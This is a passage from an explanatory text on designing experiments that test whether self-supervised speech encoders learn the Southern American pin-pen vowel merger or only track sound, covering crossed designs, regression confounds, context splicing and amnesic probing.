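| Both speakers have the merger | Both say [pɪn] | One says [pɪn], the other [pɛn] |
| Only one speaker has the merger | Both say [pɛn] | The merged speaker says [pɪn], the other [pɛn] |

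An encoder that follows sound should put the pairs in the left column close together and those in the right column far apart, while one that follows the vowel system should put the pairs in the top row close together and those in the bottom row far apart. Both accounts make the same prediction for two merged speakers who both say [pɪn], and for a merged [pɪn] against an unmerged [pɛn]. Their predictions differ only where merged speakers differ in sound, or where a merged and an unmerged speaker sound alike. A study that tested only pairs where the predictions match could not show which account is right, even if the encoder scored perfectly.

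Nobody can recognise the merger from a single [pɛn], so the encoder needs to process more of the person's speech. A sentence such as "Tim and Jen bought a pen" is enough, because a merged speaker uses one vowel in "Tim", "Jen" and "pen", and an unmerged speaker uses two. "Tim" and "Jen" also come well before "pen". Encoder vectors contain traces of neighbouring phones, so if those words came right before the test vowel, its vector could look distinctive just because they were next to it.

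Gauthier and colleagues varied sound and grammatical role separately in a similar way. They used the [z] at the end of "daughters", "enters" and "haze", which is respectively a plural ending, a verb ending and part of the word itself. The plural endings of "daughters", "lips" and "cheeses" share a role but are pronounced [z], [s] and [ɪz].

### Choosing the speakers and words

The researchers have to test each person for the pin-pen merger, because where someone lives doesn't reliably show whether they have it. *The effect of perceived speaker age* describes "pin" and "pen" separating again among Anglo Houstonians, and the merger is becoming less common in other large Southern cities too. Each person needs both a pronunciation test and a listening test, because the 2021 survey found that near merger was fairly common, where people pronounced the two vowels differently but couldn't hear the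 difference. It isn't clear whether these speakers count as merged or unmerged, so they should form a separate group.

The labels shouldn't come from software that can choose which vowel label to assign. Shi (2019) changed the pronunciation dictionary of a program that marks where each sound begins and ends, to help it identify the merger in an archive of Southern speech. The measured separation between the two vowels before nasals increased, even though the recordings were the same. The apparent strength of a merger can therefore depend partly on the labelling method.

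The illustrative experiment would divide its material like this:

| | Used to fit the probe or regression | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 60, half of them merged | 40 others, half of them merged |
| Words the merger affects | "pin"/"pen", "tin"/"ten" | "him"/"hem", "gym"/"gem" |
| Foils, where it should not apply | "pit"/"pet", "bid"/"bed" | "lit"/"let", "knit"/"net" |
| Recording | Studio microphone, reading aloud | Phone, describing pictures |

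Half of the merged speakers in each set say [ɪ] and half say [ɛ]. Every speaker records the words on both microphones and in both styles, so neither predicts who has the merger. The researchers then repeat the analysis with the microphones and styles swapped. A classifier that has learned the sound of a studio reading should fail on the phone recordings, as the German accent classifiers did when the speaking style changed. "Knit" and "net" are the strictest foils because their nasal comes before the vowel.

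Suppose a probe tries to identify merged speakers from the vowel of "pen" alone. The quarter of speakers who say [ɪ] are all merged, so the probe can classify them correctly. Of those who say [ɛ], two thirds are unmerged, so the best guess is "unmerged", which is right for another half of all speakers. The probe can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy. A higher score on new speakers means the vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

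| Comparison on new speakers and words | If the encoder follows sound | If it has learned the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Two merged speakers, [pɪn] and [pɛn] | As far apart as they sound | Closer than they sound |
| Merged and unmerged speakers, both [pɛn] | As close as they sound | Further apart than they sound |
| Probe for the merger on the vowel of "pen" | Up to 75% | Above 75% |
| Merged and unmerged speakers, both saying "pet" | As close as they sound | As close as they sound |

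The last row is a control for false positives. If merged and unmerged speakers are also unexpectedly far apart on "pet", the encoder is probably responding to the wider Southern accent, or to some other difference between the two groups that is unrelated to the merger. In that case, the only evidence for the merger is how much larger the effect is on "pen" than on "pet".

### Putting the comparison into a regression

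Real recordings don't fall neatly into "alike" and "different", so it is better to measure acoustic distance on a scale. For every pair of recordings of the same word, a regression can then estimate

encoder distance = b0 + b1 × acoustic distance + b2 × different category + b3 × different speaker + error

"Different category" is 1 if only one of the speakers has the merger and 0 otherwise, and "different speaker" is 1 if the recordings come from two people. The table shows the distances for two imaginary encoders. Encoder A's distances depend only on sound and voice, while encoder B's also depend on the merger.

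| Two recordings of "pen" | Acoustic distance | Different category | Different speaker | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged speaker, twice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two merged speakers, both [pɪn] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two merged speakers, [pɪn] and [pɛn] | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Merged and unmerged, both [pɛn] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Merged [pɪn], unmerged [pɛn] | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

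We can read the coefficients from the rows. Changing the speaker adds 0.08, so b3 is 0.08. Raising the acoustic distance from 1 to 4 adds 0.15, so b1 is 0.05 per unit, which leaves 0.10 for b0. Replacing a merged speaker with an unmerged one at the same acoustic distance adds nothing for encoder A and 0.12 for encoder B, so b2 is 0 for A and 0.12 for B.

The coefficient b2 is the extra distance between recordings from different categories, compared with recordings from the same category that are equally far apart in sound. It picks up every difference between the categories that the other terms miss, so it isn't a direct measure of linguistic knowledge. Each recording appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole speakers.

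### How a poor acoustic measure creates a category effect

Suppose the researchers measure acoustic distance only from the formants in the middle of the vowel, and the merged speakers also drawl, so that their vowel glides from one quality to another. A merged and an unmerged [pɛn] then match in the middle but differ at the edges, so the measured distance is 1 when the real distance is 3. Encoder A, which has not learned the merger, gives 0.10 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.08 = 0.33. The regression predicts 0.23 for a measured distance of 1, so it assigns the remaining 0.10 to b2. As a result, encoder A appears to have learned the merger almost as well as encoder B.

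Random measurement error has a similar effect. If r is the share of the variation in measured distance that is real, and Δ is how much further apart the different-category pairs really sound on average, then noise adds about

b1 × (1 − r) × Δ

to b2. With b1 = 0.05, r = 0.6 and Δ = 2, the regression reports a category effect of 0.04 that doesn't exist. A crossed design helps because it keeps Δ close to zero. But it only does so if the pairs really are matched. When researchers search through a large collection for pairs that measure as alike, they tend to find pairs whose differences the measurement missed. Measuring the chosen pairs again on fresh repetitions would reveal this.

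A practical check is to add better acoustic measures one at a time, such as how the formants move through the vowel, the vowel's duration, and the distance in an encoder trained on non-speech audio. If b2 keeps shrinking, it was probably measuring sound. If it stays the same, the case for linguistic knowledge gets stronger, though an unmeasured cue could still explain it. The surest solution is to use the same recording on both sides of the comparison, so that the acoustic difference is exactly zero.

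### The same recording in different encoders

One way to do this is to change the encoder's training instead of the recording. The researchers could train one encoder on merged speakers and another on unmerged speakers, then give both the same clear "pin", "pen", "pit" and "pet" from an unmerged speaker. The quantity of interest is

[d(pin, pen) − d(pit, pet)] in the unmerged encoder − [d(pin, pen) − d(pit, pet)] in the merged encoder

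If the unmerged encoder gives distances of 0.30 and 0.32 and the merged one gives 0.18 and 0.31, the differences are −0.02 and −0.13, so the result is −0.02 − (−0.13) = 0.11. The speaker, microphone and acoustics can't explain this result, since they are the same for both encoders. Comparing the "pit"/"pet" distances also shows whether one encoder has smaller distances overall.

The comparisons between languages described earlier have this form, and their main weakness is that the training recordings usually differ in more than language. Koga and colleagues describe an experiment in which CPC, an older encoder, became worse at telling foreign phonemes apart, much as humans do, when it trained on clean speech but not when it trained on noisy speech addressed to children. Gubian and colleagues found that the advantage of a matching training language did not extend to speaker identity, but they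 still say that separating the effects of language, amount of data and speech style needs more work. Comparing a merged and an unmerged encoder could avoid most of these problems, because researchers could record both groups of speakers in the same towns with the same equipment.

### The same sound in different contexts

The other approach keeps the encoder the same and changes the context around the sound. In the "pin" and "pen" experiment, the researchers would splice one recording of [pɪn] after "Tim and Jen bought a", spoken with or without the merger. If possible, one person who speaks both ways should record both versions. After the merged version, [pɪn] could be either word, so an encoder that has learned the merger should shift its representation of [pɪn] towards that of a clear "pen", without shifting [pɪt] towards "pet". An encoder that only adjusts each vowel to the vowels before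 it would shift both.

The foil is important because context effects aren't unique to language. Kirby and colleagues point out that researchers have found them in nonhuman animals, including Japanese quail. Their tone experiment also shows why a test should include the test syllable on its own. Listeners' judgements of an isolated syllable fall between the two extremes, and different preceding tones shift those judgements in opposite directions. In the purely self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 model, the choice of preceding tone made no difference, but adding any preceding syllable had a small effect. If the experiment had compared the isolated syllable with only one context, this could have looked like the human effect.

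In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, the preceding "t" or "s" had the most influence on the most ambiguous sounds between "l" and "r", as it does in people. The whole curve from "l" to "r" was more informative than its maximum. When researchers used only the largest shift in each layer, the untrained network and the one trained on non-speech audio also had high peaks, because their measurements were noisy.

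The most thorough recent test using context was on phone recognisers, which transcribe speech as phonemes. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, joined clips in two languages and compared how each half was transcribed there with how it was transcribed next to more speech in its own language. The scored half was the same audio both times, so any change had to come from the neighbouring language. Two recognisers and a speech synthesiser lost 32% to 79% of the phonemes that the neighbouring language lacks, but far fewer of those that both languages share. For example, one recogniser transcribed the English "r" in "right" as a French one when the rest of the sentence was French.

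The shared phonemes are a control, like "pit" and "pet", since a general loss of accuracy would lower accuracy on both kinds of phoneme. Yanuka and colleagues also followed individual phonemes that some neighbouring languages have and others lack. When the neighbouring language lacked the phoneme, the odds of keeping it fell by an extra factor of 2.2 in one recogniser and 1.3 in the other. The phoneme's acoustic difficulty can't easily explain this. However, the recognisers had learned from about 17,000 hours of speech with phonemic transcriptions, so the result doesn't show that a self-supervised encoder imposes a language's phonemes on its own.

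### Changing one cue at a time

Resynthesis software can change one property of a recording and leave the rest alone. Kirby and colleagues used it to vary only pitch across each of their 14-step series, with endpoints based on each speaker's own range. The equivalent for the pin-pen merger is a ten-step series from [pɪn] to [pɛn] and a matching series from [pɪt] to [pɛt], both of which vary only the formants and keep pitch, length and voice the same.

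An encoder that follows the acoustics should change steadily across both the [pɪt]–[pɛt] and [pɪn]–[pɛn] series. One that has learned separate categories should change little except for a jump near the middle. An encoder trained on speech that merges the two vowels before "n" should jump only in the [pɪt]–[pɛt] series. However, speakers let air through the nose while producing a vowel before "n", which blurs the first formant, so steps of equal size may be harder for any network to detect in the [pɪn]–[pɛn] series. Running both series through an encoder trained on non-speech audio would show how much of the smaller change there comes from the sound alone.

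Researchers can also change an encoder's vectors and turn them back into audio. *[b] = [d]* predicts which acoustic measure should rise or fall for each of eight features. For instance, pushing a vowel's vector in the "high" direction should lower its first formant. All eight measurements moved as predicted. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) applies the method to WavLM. It separates the vectors into content and speaker parts, changes one dimension at a time and measures properties of the rebuilt speech, such as average pitch.

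These experiments show well how a direction affects the sound. They are less useful for finding linguistic categories, because a direction that stored only the first formant would pass the "high" vowel test perfectly. Changing the sound and measuring how the vectors change is a better test for categories, because it can show whether the encoder treats equal acoustic steps differently depending on the category.

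### Removing directions from the vectors

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Amnesic probing, a method from research on text models, tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors and checking whether the model's own predictions change. Removing only that property is difficult.

*LEACE* (2023) illustrates the problem in BERT, using grammatical categories such as noun and verb. An older method, INLP, removes directions over many rounds. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. If BERT's predictions get worse after losing so many dimensions, the loss of grammatical categories may not be the reason. LEACE is designed to remove a property in one step while changing the vectors as little as possible. Removing the categories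 with LEACE had its main effect in layer 11, although probes had identified them best from earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that LEACE and the simpler mean projection passed control tests in two settings, while INLP did not.

When Huo and Dunbar subtracted phoneme information from HuBERT's vectors, the result depended on whether they first put every dimension on the same scale. After the subtraction, a phoneme probe in the ninth layer was still 58% accurate without this rescaling, but 28% accurate with it. Naowarat and colleagues propose four checks, which would apply to directions for the merger as follows.

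| Check | What the researchers test | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Can a probe find the merger in the chosen directions? | Yes |
| Leakage | Can it find the merger in what is left after removing them? | No |
| Purity | Do the chosen directions exclude other properties, such as the speaker's identity? | Yes |
| Interference | Does removing them damage other properties? | No |

Researchers should also run these checks on speakers who weren't used to find the speaker directions. LEACE guarantees that no linear trace remains in the data it was fitted to, but Naowarat and colleagues found substantial leakage in HuBERT on new data. When they fitted and tested speaker directions on the same 40 people, the scores were close to ideal, which would have been very misleading about how well the method works on other people.

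Yanuka and colleagues went further than removal and replaced one language's information with another's. They averaged the vectors for each of 16 languages, which gave 15 directions that distinguish the languages, under 2% of each model's dimensions. They then edited every frame of a recording in one language:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(c)

Here h is the frame's vector, proj keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the language directions, and c is the average vector of the target language. The recognisers' recall of phonemes found only in the original language then fell by 86% to 88% of its earlier value. Recall of phonemes shared by both languages fell only a quarter to a third as much.

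Two controls support this. Shifting a random set of 15 directions by the same amount lowered recall by only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.35 to 0.78 for the language directions. Editing towards language B added phonemes that only B uses, whereas editing towards a third language added almost none of them. The recognisers therefore use the language information they contain to select which phonemes to write.

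Negative results are harder to interpret. *ACES* (2026) removed accent directions from a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, but the gap in accuracy between accents did not shrink. Bourrel and colleagues found almost no effect when they shifted recognisers' vectors along the directions for sex, age and accent. Either the recognisers don't use those directions, or they get the same information from elsewhere in the vector. A leakage check could help to settle which. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines larger models that answer questions about audio, and shows that a model's vectors can contain information that its answers don't fully use. In one model, AF3, a readout of the internal vectors detected emotion with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing, but the model's answers covered only 60% of the range between the test's floor and ceiling.

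The interventions that tested a speech model's own output all used models trained on transcripts or text as well as audio. HuBERT predicts the cluster labels of hidden frames, and the merger experiment could use those predictions. The researchers would hide the vowel in "Tim and Jen bought a p_n" and record the probability that HuBERT gives to clusters typical of [ɪ] and of [ɛ]. If the speaker says "Jen" as [dʒɪn], HuBERT should favour [ɪ] for "p_n" but not for "p_t". A network that merely repeats the speaker's recent vowels would favour [ɪ] in both words. Removing the merger directions should weaken HuBERT's preference for [ɪ] in "p_n", but removing random directions should not.

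### Isn't every linguistic category a function of sound?

A sceptic could object that the comparison is confused. An encoder trained only on audio can learn only functions of sound, but a listener's phonemes are also functions of sound. If the encoder's function is complicated enough to separate merged from unmerged speakers, calling it "acoustic" or "linguistic" may be a matter of taste.

The premise is right, but functions of sound differ in which new cases they cover, and a test can check this. An encoder that treats "pin" and "pen" as the same could be computing any of the functions below, which give different results for other words.

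| What the encoder has learned | "pin"/"pen" | "him"/"hem" | "knit"/"net" | "pit"/"pet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ɪ] and [ɛ] merge before a nasal | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Certain familiar words sound the same | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Vowels next to any nasal are blurred | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Front vowels are blurred in this accent | Same | Same | Same | Same |

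Only the first row behaves like the Southern rule. Invented words would make the test stricter, because the encoder can't have memorised "vim" and "vem" if neither is common in its training data. Researchers could also include "pan", since the merger doesn't affect its vowel. An encoder that passed all of these tests for new speakers would have learned the pattern that linguists describe, even if it learned it from the statistics of sound. Passing a limited set of tests can't rule out every other function, but each additional word type leaves fewer alternatives.

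A test should compare the encoder with how people behave, not with a perfect rule. Near-merged speakers produce a difference between two sounds that they can't hear, so even for a human there may be no single answer to whether the sounds are one category or two. If the speakers an encoder trained on were inconsistent about "pin" and "pen", slight inconsistency in the encoder would not mean it had failed to learn the dialect.

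The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser that corrected "clea[m] pan" generalised only partially. Pouw and colleagues checked how often each test phrase occurred in the transcribed speech used to train it. "Mad brother" never occurred there, yet the recogniser correctly transcribed "ma[b] brother" as "mad brother". English allows this change before a "b". "Great match" occurred 43 times, but the recogniser transcribed "grea[k] match" as "greak match", a change that the following "m" doesn't explain. In both cases it followed the English rule rather than the frequency of the phrase. Across the test phrases, though, the probability it gave to the intended consonant rose with phrase frequency (rank correlation 0.40), so familiar word pairs seem to have helped as well.
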